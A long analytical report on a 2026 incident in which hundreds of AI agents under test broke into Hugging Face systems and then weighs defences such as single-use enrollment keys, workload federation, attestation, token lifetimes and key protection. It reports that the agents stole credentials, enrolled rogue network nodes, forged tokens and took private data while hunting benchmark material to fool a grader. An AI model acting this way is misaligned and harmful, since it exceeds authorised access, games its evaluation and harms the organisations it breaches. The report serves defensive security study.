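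The company itself lost more. OpenAI reports that agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform. On July 13, the agents modified a private source repository and submitted a draft change, which triggered an automated test that ran code for them. The change never became part of a release. This is hard to reconcile with noze's summary, which says a review found no unauthorised commits or branches. Delinea makes a narrower claim that is consistent with both companies' accounts, saying that the agents could write to internal repositories but no change was released.

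People with no connection to the test may have obtained some of the stolen material. HiddenLayer, a security company, found that the agents had stored tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories. Two of these were open to any visitor when HiddenLayer's software reached them, and subscribers to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, could still download copies of the files. The agents had encrypted some of what they stored.

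Hugging Face also had to replace every token and credential its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuild a core cluster from scratch. Delinea attributes this work to the way Hugging Face had stored its credentials. When many systems share long-lived keys, the owner can't prove which systems an intruder didn't reach, so it must assume the intruder reached them all.

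The harm was limited partly because some systems refused the agents' requests, and partly because the agents were looking for information about a test and sent their potentially destructive cloud commands in a mode that only simulates the result. An extortionist with the same administrator rights could have done much more damage in the clusters the agents controlled.

### Old mistakes or a new kind of search?

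Commentators disagree about whether the intrusion showed anything new. Krol, in a comment on Hugging Face's timeline, argued that the whole chain fits a 2011 model of intrusions and needed only techniques that professional security testers already use by hand. The mistakes that let the agents in support this view, since storing passwords in a program's settings, sharing one credential among clusters and giving a component too much permission are all familiar errors. Even Delinea, which thinks something important has changed, concedes that a human intruder would have got through the same gaps.

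The other view is that with agents, it takes much less effort to find a route through many ordinary weaknesses. Any one of Hugging Face's mistakes might have looked tolerable to the team responsible for it, but the combination was dangerous, and an intruder could discover it only by trying many things that led nowhere. According to Fortune (2026), most of the agents' actions failed, but Hugging Face believes that agents let an attacker try many more routes and abandon failed ones faster.

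The record of actions gives this second view some support. The replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* contains 17,613 actions between July 9 and 13, 7,677 of them on July 11, by noze's figures. Delinea calculates that only 271 actions, or about 1.5%, belong to the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal network. A skilled person could carry out 271 actions in a day or two, but would need much longer for the thousands of others and would have more reason to give up.

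Speed seems to have mattered less. The recovered actions average one every 22 seconds over four and a half days, and one every 11 seconds on the busiest day. A person can enter commands at that rate for a while, though not for days without sleep. The true rate was probably higher, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs. The agents took almost ten hours to get from first contact with the cluster's management software to control of its machines, while CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminal groups is 29 minutes. These figures measure different things, but they give no sign that the agents were unusually quick.

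The number of agents mattered more. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent found the leaked tokens and later the first flaw. Another agent reproduced the flaw and posted its method on the message board, and hundreds then dropped other projects to join. A different agent was the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers and became a coordinator of the attack. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Human intruders can share discoveries too, but few can put hundreds of people on a promising lead within hours.

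The claim that such attacks are cheap is the weakest part of the argument. Delinea writes that agents can test combinations of weaknesses "for free", but neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers have published what it cost to run the 700 agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits just to analyse the records over six days. The attack may have cost more or less than that, but an ordinary criminal group would notice a bill of that size. The agents also wasted much of their effort by duplicating one another's work and sometimes coming into conflict.

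The two views are compatible, because old mistakes created the route to administrator access and the agents' search uncovered it in July 2026. Hugging Face combined them in the last line of its timeline: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Krol is right that a person could have done the same, but an organisation that tolerates a weakness is usually relying on nobody taking the trouble to combine it with others, which is riskier when the intruder is hundreds of persistent agents.

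No one knows how long such agents would have persisted. Many of their runs ended around the start of July 12, for reasons the researchers could not determine. By that morning, the runs of every central coordinator the researchers had identified had ended. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because these runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little that would help them fool the grader. Hugging Face did not cut off their access until the next day.

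## Does device enrollment assume a person with a device?

Enrolling a staff laptop assumes a person, because somebody sits at it and signs in. Servers and automated test machines have nobody to sign in, so organisations often give them a secret to present instead. AI agents used one of these secrets, an enrollment key, to register 181 devices at Hugging Face.

### Three ways to become a known device

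A staff laptop is usually enrolled through device management, which lets an organisation configure and inspect the machines it owns. The company or its supplier often records the laptop's serial number before delivery. When the employee first switches it on, the laptop contacts the management service, and she signs in with her password and a second factor. The service then installs its software and gives the laptop a certificate to identify itself later. Enrollment relies mainly on her sign-in as proof, but an administrator has also approved it in advance, by listing the laptop or by deciding which staff may enroll one. The laptop gets the access that policy allows this employee on a device in good condition.

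A private mesh network, such as the one Hugging Face ran with Tailscale's software, connects machines, called nodes, directly to one another over encrypted links. Tailscale's *Tailnet Lock* explains that a joining machine generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to a coordination server. The server ties the public key to an identity and passes it to the other nodes. If a person is enrolling the machine, they provide that identity by signing in through a browser. According to Flavio Copes' independent guide, *Automation and device trust*, second factors then apply and the node belongs to that person. The node gets its owner's access, and its key expires after 180 days by default. Some organisations also have an administrator approve each device.

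Tailscale's *Auth keys* describes how to enroll a server, which has nobody to open the browser, using a key that an administrator generates beforehand. The administrator decides whether the key works once or many times, sets it to expire after one to 90 days, and can attach a tag, a label such as "test machine". A node enrolled with a tagged key takes its identity and access from the tag instead of from a person. The administrator can also mark the key as pre-approved, so its nodes skip the approval step.

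A build server may exist for only a few minutes. When a programmer submits a code change, a continuous integration (CI) system starts a fresh machine, builds and tests the code there, and deletes the machine. If the tests need something on the private network, the machine has to join first, which it can do by presenting a reusable key read from a secrets store. An administrator approved all such machines at once by creating the key, perhaps weeks earlier, so nobody approves each machine individually.

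Reusable keys are popular because they save work. In the Tailscale forum thread *Question about ephemeral keys and device authorization*, a user who wanted to replace cloud servers as often as nightly complained that the process worked only until the key expired, and hoped for a longer-lived one. Such a key would meet the user's need, but anyone who stole it could also use it for longer.

### 181 nodes from one key

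The key the agents found among Hugging Face's 136 stored secrets was meant for CI machines. According to Intelliway's summary of the company's timeline, the agents first used it to enroll a machine they had already compromised. Between 01:03 and 04:38 UTC on July 12, they enrolled sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs), each time with a random machine name and a new internet address. Tailscale (2026) reports that they copied the key into a series of sandboxes outside Hugging Face and used it over several days, and that all 181 nodes received the same access as a CI machine.

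Delinea reports that the CI tag let the nodes reach both the internal networks used for testing and a connector between the private network and the company's source code. According to NetFoundry's *Hugging Face Breach*, the connector issued tokens for GitHub, the code-hosting service, without further authentication. OpenAI confirms that by enrolling an outside environment, the agents got around the network protections on Hugging Face's code repositories and took data they could not otherwise have reached.

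A few sandboxes that restarted often could account for most of the 181 nodes. Delinea reports that the agents' software kept a node's identity only in memory, and according to Tailscale's documentation, a node that loses its key when it restarts comes back as a different node. OpenAI describes enrolling only one outside environment, a test application that another company hosted. The network still accepted each node as a new CI machine.

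Tailscale says that nobody found or exploited a vulnerability in its software. The company has an interest in saying so, but NetFoundry, which sells a competing product and criticises Tailscale's design at length, doesn't report one either. The key was real and carried permission to add CI nodes. It proved only that whoever presented it had a secret, not which machine was asking, where that machine ran or who controlled it. Delinea notes that the requests came from unusual places, but nothing in the path checked their origin.

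NetFoundry calls the key "non-expiring", which conflicts with Tailscale's 90-day maximum. The nodes' lifetime is a bigger problem than the key's, because revoking a key does not remove the nodes it has already enrolled, and tagged nodes do not expire by default. Unless the key was a type whose nodes disappear after going offline, an administrator would have had to delete the agents' nodes separately.

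Signing in on each device was the only step that needed a human, and the key had already removed it, so even a short script could have enrolled just as many nodes.

### Single-use keys and platform-signed tokens

Avery Pennarun, who wrote Tailscale's post-mortem, recommends several changes to enrollment, along with network logging and proxies that keep stored credentials away from programs. The simplest enrollment change is to use one-off keys. A stolen one-off key would have let the agents enroll at most one node instead of 181, and none if its owner had already used it. One node might still have been enough, since a single node with CI access already had the route to the source code.

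A CI system that starts hundreds of machines needs a steady supply of single-use keys. Tailscale lets it create them on demand with an OAuth client, a standing credential that can make keys only for certain tags. Flavio Copes sees that limit as the main security benefit, since an intruder in the CI system could enroll CI nodes but not other kinds of server. The limit would have helped little at Hugging Face, where the stolen key was already restricted to CI nodes. NetFoundry says single-use keys and related measures eliminate the problem of one key enrolling 181 nodes, but that is true only if the thief gets one of the keys and not the credential that creates them. Tailscale's *Key and secret management* notes that each key's creation is logged and can trigger a notification, but a busy CI system would produce hundreds of them.

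Workload identity federation replaces a stored password or key with a workload identity, which a platform gives to a program it is running. Tailscale's *Workload identity federation* describes how a CI machine can use one to join a Tailscale network. An administrator first tells Tailscale which platform to trust, such as Amazon's cloud or GitHub, and writes rules that match particular workloads to tags. When a job starts, it asks its platform for a signed token that names the job and the service the token is for. Tailscale checks the token's signature, expiry time and intended service, and whether the job matches the rules. If every check passes, Tailscale returns a short-lived token that the machine uses to join.

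*OIDC workload identity on AWS* (2025), by the security consultancy Latacora, points out that access rules can use facts the platform has verified. For example, an organisation can write a rule that admits every server with a certain role in its production account, without giving any of them a key.

This remedy fits the Hugging Face case best. The 136 secrets would not have included a CI enrollment key. If a production worker had requested a token from its platform, the token would have identified it as a production worker, and a careful rule for CI machines would have rejected that token.

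Pennarun goes further, saying that with careful configuration there is "no way to use this credential anywhere but in CI". Tailscale's own documentation doesn't fully support this. The checks it lists concern the token's contents, and none establishes that the machine presenting the token is the one that requested it. On Amazon's cloud, the token names the cloud role that requested it. The agents had already used a stolen role's temporary credentials from outside Hugging Face, so an intruder who stole the credentials of a CI machine's role might be able to request a valid token from elsewhere. These credentials would be harder to steal and would soon expire, which is a large improvement on a key that lasts for weeks, but an intruder could still use them from another machine.

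Mistakes in the matching rules are another risk. Tailscale allows wildcards in them, so a loose pattern can admit unintended workloads. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its own federation system, one issuer serves every customer organisation, so a token can have a valid signature, issuer, recipient and expiry time and still belong to another organisation. Only the fields that name the organisation show whose token it is. OpenAI also warns in its documentation that a matching recipient does not compensate for a failed identity check, and recommends separate rules for workloads that need different permissions.

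Federation also takes work to set up. Each Amazon account needs its own entry, and the platform that signs the tokens must be reachable from the public internet, which rules out some private build systems. Pennarun accepts that enrollment keys are still useful for machines that have no platform identity. He also admits that too few customers use federation and that Tailscale should have done more to steer them towards it.

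### Keys tied to hardware

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that protects secrets from the rest of the computer. Pennarun recommends using one to bind each node's key to its machine, but concedes that this would have come too late at Hugging Face. The agents created new node identities rather than copying an existing one, and a TPM in an agent's sandbox would have protected the agent's key.

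It does address node cloning. In Tailscale's *Encrypting data at rest, one OS at a time* (2025), Andrew Lytvynov explains that an intruder who copies the file holding a node's private key can impersonate the node from another machine. To Tailscale's server, the clone looks like the same device on a different network. Tailscale can encrypt the file so that only the original machine's TPM can unlock it. An intruder who reads the file but can't run programs on that machine then gets nothing useful.

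The node's key does not stay inside the chip, however, because Tailscale uses a type of key that most TPMs don't support. The decrypted key stays in the computer's memory while the software runs. Lytvynov says the encryption does not stop an intruder who can run code with full control of the machine, and the agents had that level of control on 11 of Hugging Face's machines. Pennarun writes that a TPM can "prevent export" of the node key, which is too strong for this design. Tailscale's *Secure node state storage* claims only that it makes cloning "more difficult".

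Most Linux and Windows users do not have even this protection, because it is off unless they turn it on. Tailscale introduced it as an option in 2025 and later made it the default. In January 2026, Tailscale (2026) announced that it was again off by default on those two systems, though it remains on for Apple and Android devices. Tailscale made the change for reliability, because a bad firmware update can reset a TPM, and the software then can't read its own file and won't start. The engineer who made the decision, writing on a public forum as awly, said that TPMs suit organisations with good control of their devices, but that Tailscale's users have too many different kinds of machine to support by default.

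Device enrollment is also difficult for software that moves between machines. Releasebot's *Tailscale Release Notes* records that Tailscale stopped adding hardware keys to the stored state of its Kubernetes containers so that customers could move the containers from one machine to another. Lytvynov also found that some customers had come to depend on cloning, copying one approved node's identity into the images they used to make new machines. Binding a key to one piece of hardware breaks both practices, because it stops customers as well as thieves from using a node's identity on another machine.

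### Signed admission and device posture

Tailscale's Tailnet Lock requires a trusted node to sign each new node's public key, and the other nodes refuse to connect to any machine without that signature. Tailscale designed it mainly so that customers would not have to trust Tailscale, but it also helps against a stolen enrollment key. With Tailnet Lock on, the agents' sandboxes could still have registered with the coordination server, but they could not have connected to any other node.

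This protection depends on how the organisation handles automation. Signing each build server by hand would be impractical, so Tailscale lets administrators sign an enrollment key in advance. Nodes that join with that key need no separate signature. If Hugging Face had used Tailnet Lock with a pre-signed, reusable CI key, the agents would have stolen the signature along with the key.

Pennarun suggests a better arrangement, in which the customer programs the signing node to check each request, for example by refusing CI nodes from outside a certain range of internet addresses. That check should have stopped the outside sandboxes, but it might not have stopped the first enrollment, which came from a compromised machine inside Hugging Face. He says setting this up would take "some work", and the signing system has other drawbacks. It is off by default and available only on the Personal and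 Enterprise plans. A customer who needs to turn it off, but has lost the secrets for doing so and never gave one to Tailscale, may be unable to recover the network.

The last change is a device posture check, which tests a machine's condition, like the check the HR officer's laptop had to pass. For example, Tailscale can record whether a node encrypts its stored identity, and an organisation could restrict nodes that don't. The agents' nodes, which stored nothing on disk, might have failed this test, but so might many genuine build servers, which often have no TPM. A posture check is also weak if it relies on reports from software the intruder controls. Pennarun says that anyone could easily modify Tailscale's program to stop it from sending telemetry, and someone who can do that may also be able to make it send false reports.

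### Proof of what is running

Attestation is meant to solve this problem by using hardware to provide evidence of what software is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chipmaker's technology, describes a report that is signed with a key rooted in the processor and includes a measurement, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software loaded at the start. Without such evidence, a remote party can't tell the right program from a substitute. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) likewise distinguishes between an AI agent's credential, which establishes an identity, and attestation, which establishes what is running behind that identity and where.

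Machines that exist for a few minutes can also use attestation. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes a system that gives each automatically created group of containers a signed proof. The proof covers the group's identity, its network rules, the machine it runs on, its public key for the private network and an expiry time. A separate service checks the proof before releasing any secrets. Under a scheme like this, copying a CI machine's enrollment secret to a sandbox would achieve nothing, because the sandbox could not obtain a proof covering its own network key.

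*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for human and AI identities, turns this into a general rule that an enrollment credential is never sufficient by itself. A long-lived credential must be cryptographically bound to a registered workload, and a one-time credential must travel over a channel that has already authenticated the right workload. Hugging Face's reusable key would break this rule, and so would a one-time key that a program reads from a shared store.

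Other designs use the network address as extra evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a service that records a machine's address when it first passes attestation, so that someone who copies its encrypted disk will struggle to start it elsewhere. This works for a server that keeps the same address, but build servers that get a new one for every job would need a looser rule.

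These are mostly designs rather than evidence from real intrusions, and the standards are unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has published a general architecture for remote attestation, but *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) could cite only drafts for putting attestation evidence inside the tokens that workloads present. An organisation that wants both attestation and federation will probably have to build part of the connection itself.

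### When the intruder holds a genuine machine

This kind of attestation can also miss a takeover that happens after a machine starts. Better standards won't change that, because attestation measures the software the machine loaded. Hugging Face's workers had loaded the right software, and the agents then took them over through flaws in it. A compromised worker could still have produced a valid report about how it started.

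No form of enrollment helps much once an intruder has full control of a machine. Lytvynov writes that such an intruder can make requests as that node "regardless of anything we do". Hardware binding can limit where the intruder can use the machine's identity and for how long. NetFoundry describes the ideal version, in which the intruder can use the identity only while they control the machine, and loses it when the owner revokes it. NetFoundry is advertising its own product, and customers must opt in to its hardware binding, but the principle is sound. It would have limited the agents to the machines they had actually compromised, and rebuilding a machine would have removed its access.

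An intruder who can create genuine machines is harder to contain. The agents were able to start new programs in several of Hugging Face's clusters. If the platform gives every new program an identity, it will give one to the intruder's program too, and that identity will correctly record where the program runs. In such a system, permission to start programs is in effect permission to enroll devices, so an organisation should guard it accordingly.

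Human approval is a poor fit for this kind of enrollment. Tailscale (2022) advised customers who wanted approval only for end-user devices to give their servers pre-authorised keys, which skip the step. If a company starts 300 build servers a day and a person takes one minute to approve each, the work takes five hours a day, and many of the servers would wait longer for approval than they need to do their jobs. The approver would also have little information to judge by, because the agents' nodes had random names and the CI tag, and a real build server can look much the same. It is better for a person to review the matching rules, which change rarely and decide what every later machine can do.

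Limits on the rate of enrollment can work, but they can also miss intruders and block legitimate work. Even if all 181 enrollments had fallen between 01:03 and 04:38 on July 12, the average would have been about 50 an hour. A company that starts 100 build servers in a busy hour would need a limit above 100 an hour, and the agents could have stayed under it, especially early on a Sunday when few programmers are working. A lower limit at night would interfere with overnight tests. An intruder could also use up the allowance and block real builds. A cap on the total number of nodes per key would have reduced the damage more reliably, but Tailscale's documentation lists only single-use and reusable keys.

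A more useful check would compare each new node with the list of jobs that the CI system has started. It would reject a sandbox's first attempt if no job matched, however slowly the intruder worked. Federation does something close to this when its rules are narrow enough to identify a particular workflow, and a programmable signing node could do it directly. The check would not stop an intruder who controls the CI system, because that intruder can start a real job.

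## Do federation and token lifetimes assume a slow attacker?

Employees' sign-ins to outside applications and many links between online services rely on signed tokens much like those that can replace an enrollment key. Fast software can't forge the signature any more easily than a person can. The expiry time protects less against a fast intruder, who can do a lot in an hour, and not at all against one who can make new tokens.

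### How one system vouches for an identity to another

Three standards cover most of this traffic. The oldest, Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML), is common in workplaces. When an employee opens an outside application, such as an expenses site, the site sends her browser to her employer's identity provider. The provider checks who she is and gives the browser a signed statement to take back to the site. The statement names her, the provider and the intended site, and sets a short validity period.

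OAuth handles permission rather than sign-in. It lets someone give a program access to part of their account at another service without sharing their password. For example, a sales team might let a chat tool read its customer database. An authorization server then issues the tool an access token, and often a longer-lived refresh token that the tool can exchange for new access tokens. After a person approves the link once, the tool can keep using it for months.

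OpenID Connect adds sign-in to OAuth. The provider issues an ID token, a signed statement of who signed in, when, and to which application. When a CI machine joins a private network through its platform, it presents a token in the same format, but the token names a job instead of a person.

A careful receiver checks the signature against the issuer's public key and confirms that the issuer has authority over the account. It also checks that the token lists it as the intended recipient and has not expired. For a sign-in, it confirms that the token responds to a request it made, so that nobody can replay an old token. A service that receives an access token checks whether the token's permissions cover the request.

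Many receivers check tokens without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the receiver may not learn that the issuer has cancelled a token. It can instead ask the issuer about every token, but this adds delay and makes the issuer a single point of failure.

None of these checks establishes that the sender is the client that received the token. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which are popular because a client only has to attach a string of characters to each request, but this also makes them easy for a thief to use. According to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a Chinese espionage group called Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 by capturing a token from an engineer's compromised device and replaying it to sign in as that engineer. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI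 reports, agents confirmed that a stolen token for the company's messaging platform worked through several chains of relays, so it did not matter where the requests came from.

### How many actions a stolen token buys

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, or roughly 160 an hour. As an illustration, suppose an intruder steals a token just after it is issued and uses it steadily at that rate. The intruder could take about 14 actions if the token lasts five minutes, 160 if it lasts an hour and 3,900 if it lasts a day.

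More generally, let r be the intruder's action rate, L the time left before the token expires, and R the time until revocation takes effect at every receiver. The number of actions N then has an upper bound:

N ≤ r × min(L, R)

A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or is revoked, whichever comes first. If an organisation revokes a day-long token after 30 minutes, the thief gets about 80 actions instead of 3,900. With a five-minute token, revocation hardly matters, because the token will usually expire before anyone notices the theft.

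In the opposite case, OpenAI reports that on July 9 the package server its agents were exploiting issued them access tokens that were valid for a year but didn't carry administrator rights. A rate of 160 actions an hour would allow about 1.4 million actions in a year. OpenAI blocked its research workloads' access to the server on July 20, so a more useful figure is the roughly 42,000 actions possible in 11 days.

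The formula gives an upper limit only if r is the intruder's fastest rate. If r is an average, the result is an estimate that intruders can exceed, because they work in bursts. By noze's figures, the agents averaged about 320 actions an hour on their busiest day. One request a second is more than ten times that rate, and Anthropic observed GTG-1002's activity peak at several operations a second.

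| Token lifetime | Average rate (160 an hour) | Busiest day (320 an hour) | One request a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14 | 27 | 300 |
| 1 hour | 160 | 320 | 3,600 |
| 24 hours | 3,900 | 7,700 | 86,400 |

The average also comes from a count that combines actions inside Hugging Face with commands the agents ran on an outside machine they used as a base and answers they submitted to the test. Hugging Face rebuilt the actions from logs on that machine, according to its summary, which Schneier on Security quotes.

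Copying a bearer token to more agents multiplies the rate at which it can be used. If ten agents shared a five-minute token and each took 160 actions an hour, they would get about 140 actions from it rather than 14. Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 attacking agents, and the recovered actions come to only 25 each. Even allowing for missing logs, a group of that size could have used a shared token much faster than the average suggests.

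Harm also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of actions. At Hugging Face, the agents got 136 keys by reading one stored object. A short token lifetime protects well against someone copying a million records one page at a time, but poorly against a single well-chosen request, and an attacker who can make 14 requests can make several of those.

### Intruders who can renew their tokens

Short lifetimes also lose most of their value if the intruder can renew the token. Someone who obtains 288 five-minute tokens in a row has a full day of access and can take the same 3,900 actions as someone with a day-long token. L must then represent the time until the intruder can no longer renew.

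The agents at Hugging Face could ask the cluster for new 24-hour tokens. Delinea says organisations rarely keep track of who can request such tokens, though this access amounts to the power to create identities.

Human attackers had already exploited renewable access. In August 2025, intruders stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's chat tool, which many businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. Over about ten days, they exported data from hundreds of organisations and searched it for passwords and keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on August 20. Waiting for the access tokens to expire would not have been enough, because refresh tokens can be used to obtain new ones.

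One defence is to change the refresh token every time the client uses it. If someone presents an old token again, that shows two parties hold copies, and the issuer can cancel both. This works as well against software as against a person, but it detects the theft only when the genuine client or the thief presents a token that the other has already used. A fast thief can do a great deal before then. It also can't detect a thief who has taken over the client itself, because only one copy is then in use.

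Short lifetimes have another benefit that depends much less on the attacker's speed, because many stolen credentials have been exposed for some time before an attacker finds them. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, and credentials for an outside storage account in an archive of publicly posted text. Five-minute tokens would almost certainly have expired before the agents found them.

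The agents were not especially quick, even with newly stolen credentials. In OpenAI's timeline, a Hugging Face worker disclosed its credentials at 04:38 on July 11, and an agent posted credentials on the shared message board 26 minutes later. The agents took 45 minutes to go from finding the storage account's credentials to their first confirmed upload with them. About 65 minutes passed between the theft of the network enrollment key, as timed by OpenAI, and its first use, as timed by Hugging Face. Credentials with a five-minute lifetime would have expired before the end of all three delays, and credentials with a one-hour lifetime only before the end of the last. However, the agents had little reason to hurry with credentials that lasted for weeks. An agent that finds a five-minute token can read its expiry time and use it immediately.

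Very short lifetimes also have drawbacks. A client with five-minute tokens must renew them 288 times a day, versus 24 times for hour-long tokens. If the issuer fails, every client using five-minute tokens loses access within five minutes. Organisations that choose an hour or a day are often protecting themselves from outages, and they accept larger losses from token theft.

### Why a stolen signing key defeats short lifetimes

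An issuer writes the expiry time into each token before signing it, so an intruder who has stolen the signing key can choose the expiry time, along with the user's name and permissions. Even if receivers refuse any token valid for more than five minutes, the intruder can make another as soon as the last one expires. Regardless of token lifetime, the number of actions the intruder can take is their action rate multiplied by the time until every receiver stops trusting the key.

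Multifactor authentication doesn't help either. The identity provider checks the user's second factor, and the receiving service gets only the provider's signed statement. An attacker who forges that statement can include a claim that the user passed every check.

The best-known early case is the SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in December 2020. Russian intelligence operatives hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. Inside some of the organisations that installed it, they stole the key used to sign SAML statements, then forged statements to get into cloud services, including email, as legitimate users. They had months to work, and the method did not require speed.

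Storm-0558 returned to Microsoft in 2023 with a stolen signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the group used the key to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, which is only about 60 an hour if spread evenly over six weeks.

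Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, more than two years before the attack. But staff still had to replace the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after that process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic alert for the age of active keys. The key's long life therefore did not reflect a judgement about how fast attackers move.

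The theft did much more harm because Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, accepted signatures made with the stolen key, which should have worked only for personal accounts. Microsoft had begun publishing the keys for personal and work accounts in one shared list without properly updating the software that receivers used to tell them apart. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but has never established how Storm-0558 got the key.

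Withdrawing a key can also take longer than expected, because receivers keep copies of keys and of past decisions, and the withdrawal is complete only when the last receiver stops accepting the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, and that by June 27 it had also cleared stored data from other systems to invalidate credentials derived from the key. The dates are slightly odd, since the Board also reports that Microsoft discovered the forged tokens only on June 26.

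### Forged tokens at Hugging Face and OpenAI

The agents stole a signing key from Hugging Face and used it to make their own short-lived identity tokens. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying that holding such a key is "broader than holding a stolen token".

Accounts differ on what these tokens gave access to. Delinea writes that the forged tokens "were only observed reading the agent's own private datasets". OpenAI describes more serious access. According to its timeline, a forged token worked against Hugging Face's internal storage service at 09:50 on July 12, and agents then began scanning datasets. Later that day, an agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, one of the two benchmarks whose material the agents were looking for.

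Hugging Face's timeline is consistent with OpenAI's account but does not confirm it. The five customer datasets that the agents accessed may well include a private CyberGym file, but Hugging Face's summary does not link those datasets to any particular credential.

OpenAI's version is probably right. OpenAI could read the agents' side of the exchange, its account gives the file's size and where the agent downloaded it, and it had no obvious reason to invent a more damaging result. Delinea was working from what Hugging Face had published by then, and the word "observed" does not rule out reads that the victim had not traced. If OpenAI is right, the forged tokens reached another user's private data, although the harm was still small compared with what the key made possible.

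The agents also forged administrator tokens for OpenAI's own package server, in two ways. In June they did it without a signing key, by exploiting the flaw that let an invalid signature pass. An agent submitted the forged token with a genuine refresh token, which it had obtained using a credential that OpenAI had given to many of its agents. No limit on token lifetimes would have prevented this.

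OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July. On July 13, agents ran their own code on the rebuilt server, stole its signing key and forged an administrator token, which the server accepted. Half an hour later, they were using the token to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

The same key worked again six days later, on July 19. Agents running a different model in a separate test found the stolen key, the material needed to decrypt it and the code for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left these in a part of the server that anyone with access could read without signing in. The new agents made another administrator token, which the server also accepted. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running on the server because they could generate new credentials at any time.

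At the illustrative rate of 160 actions an hour, six days would allow about 23,000 actions. Five-minute tokens would not have reduced that number, and neither would stopping the first group of agents, because the key remained available to the next group.

An issuer can sometimes detect forged tokens. Microsoft recognised Storm-0558's tokens as forgeries because they should have come from its identity system but had not, and because the attacker had signed them with a key for consumer accounts. An issuer that records every token it creates can also compare that record with the tokens its services receive, and treat any unrecorded token as a forgery. Delinea therefore goes too far when it argues that a forged token contains no anomaly, so "detection has nothing to work with" and replacing the key is the only remedy. It is right about receivers that check tokens on their own, since they have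 no such record, and right that an organisation has to replace a stolen key, however it discovers the theft.

### Tokens that work for only one client

Sender-constrained tokens protect against the use of stolen tokens, but not against stolen signing keys. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the client's public key or certificate in the token, and the client must prove to the receiver that it holds the matching private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has standardised the two main ways of proving this.

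Mutual TLS, which the IETF standardised for OAuth in 2020, uses the encrypted connection to tie a token to its client. In ordinary web traffic only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it holds the private key, and the service compares the client's certificate with the fingerprint in the token. This suits connections between servers. It is awkward in browsers, and in networks where a separate machine handles encryption, because that machine must forward reliable details of the client's certificate along with the request.

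Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a 2023 standard, puts the proof that a client holds its private key in the request itself. For every request, the client signs a short message containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the access token. The signed message can pass through intermediate machines unchanged, and a copy is of little use for a different request.

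Both methods stop a thief who has only the token. The 14 user tokens in the public dataset would have been useless without their owners' private keys, and extra speed doesn't help a thief guess a missing key. Posting the tokens on a message board would not have helped the other agents either. This may be the greatest benefit against a group of agents, because one agent's discovery no longer gives hundreds of others the same access.

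Neither method helps much if the private key is stored beside the token. The flaw that exposed a Hugging Face worker's settings would also have exposed a private key stored there. Keeping the key in a hardware chip, or in a separate program that only makes signatures, prevents that kind of theft. An intruder who can run code on the client may still be able to request signatures, but hundreds of agents would have to send their requests through that one machine.

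An intruder who briefly controls a DPoP client could make it sign proofs dated in the future, then use them after losing access. The receiver can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the receiver has just supplied.

An attacker who steals an issuer's signing key can defeat sender constraints. The attacker creates a new key pair, puts the fingerprint of its public key in the forged token, and can then prove possession of the matching private key. Sender-constrained tokens would therefore not have stopped Storm-0558 in 2023, or the agents' forgeries at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

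Adoption is uneven. The OpenID Foundation's current security profile for banking and other high-risk services requires one method or the other. The IETF's 2025 general security guidance for OAuth recommends sender-constrained access tokens but doesn't require them, and bearer tokens are still the usual choice for programming interfaces. The Cyber Safety Review Board urged cloud providers in 2024 to adopt emerging identity standards, which suggests that even large providers had not fully adopted them. Clients and services both have to change, because a client's ability to prove possession adds no protection unless the service requires that proof.

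### Keeping the signing key out of reach

The most direct protection against forged tokens is to make the signing key impossible to copy. A hardware security module creates and stores keys and makes signatures without releasing the private key. Cloud providers rent similar protection as a service, where a program submits a token's contents and gets back a signature. Delinea recommends this arrangement in general terms: "Signing is a service you call, not a key you hold."

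With such a service in place on July 19, the later group of agents could not have found the package server's key in storage, because no copy would have existed outside the hardware. They would have had to break into the server again or find another route to the signing service. At Hugging Face, the agents could not have taken the key and used it on an outside machine.

A signing service does not stop an intruder who controls a program authorised to use it. The July 13 agents were running code on the package server, so they could probably have requested a signature on an administrator token just as the server did. A basic hardware module signs whatever an authorised program submits, without checking the content.

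A better signing service examines each token before signing it. It can refuse administrator rights to a program that only needs to issue ordinary tokens, reject long expiry times, and record what it signs. The record shows investigators every token the intruder obtained. They cannot get such a record when the intruder makes tokens outside the service.

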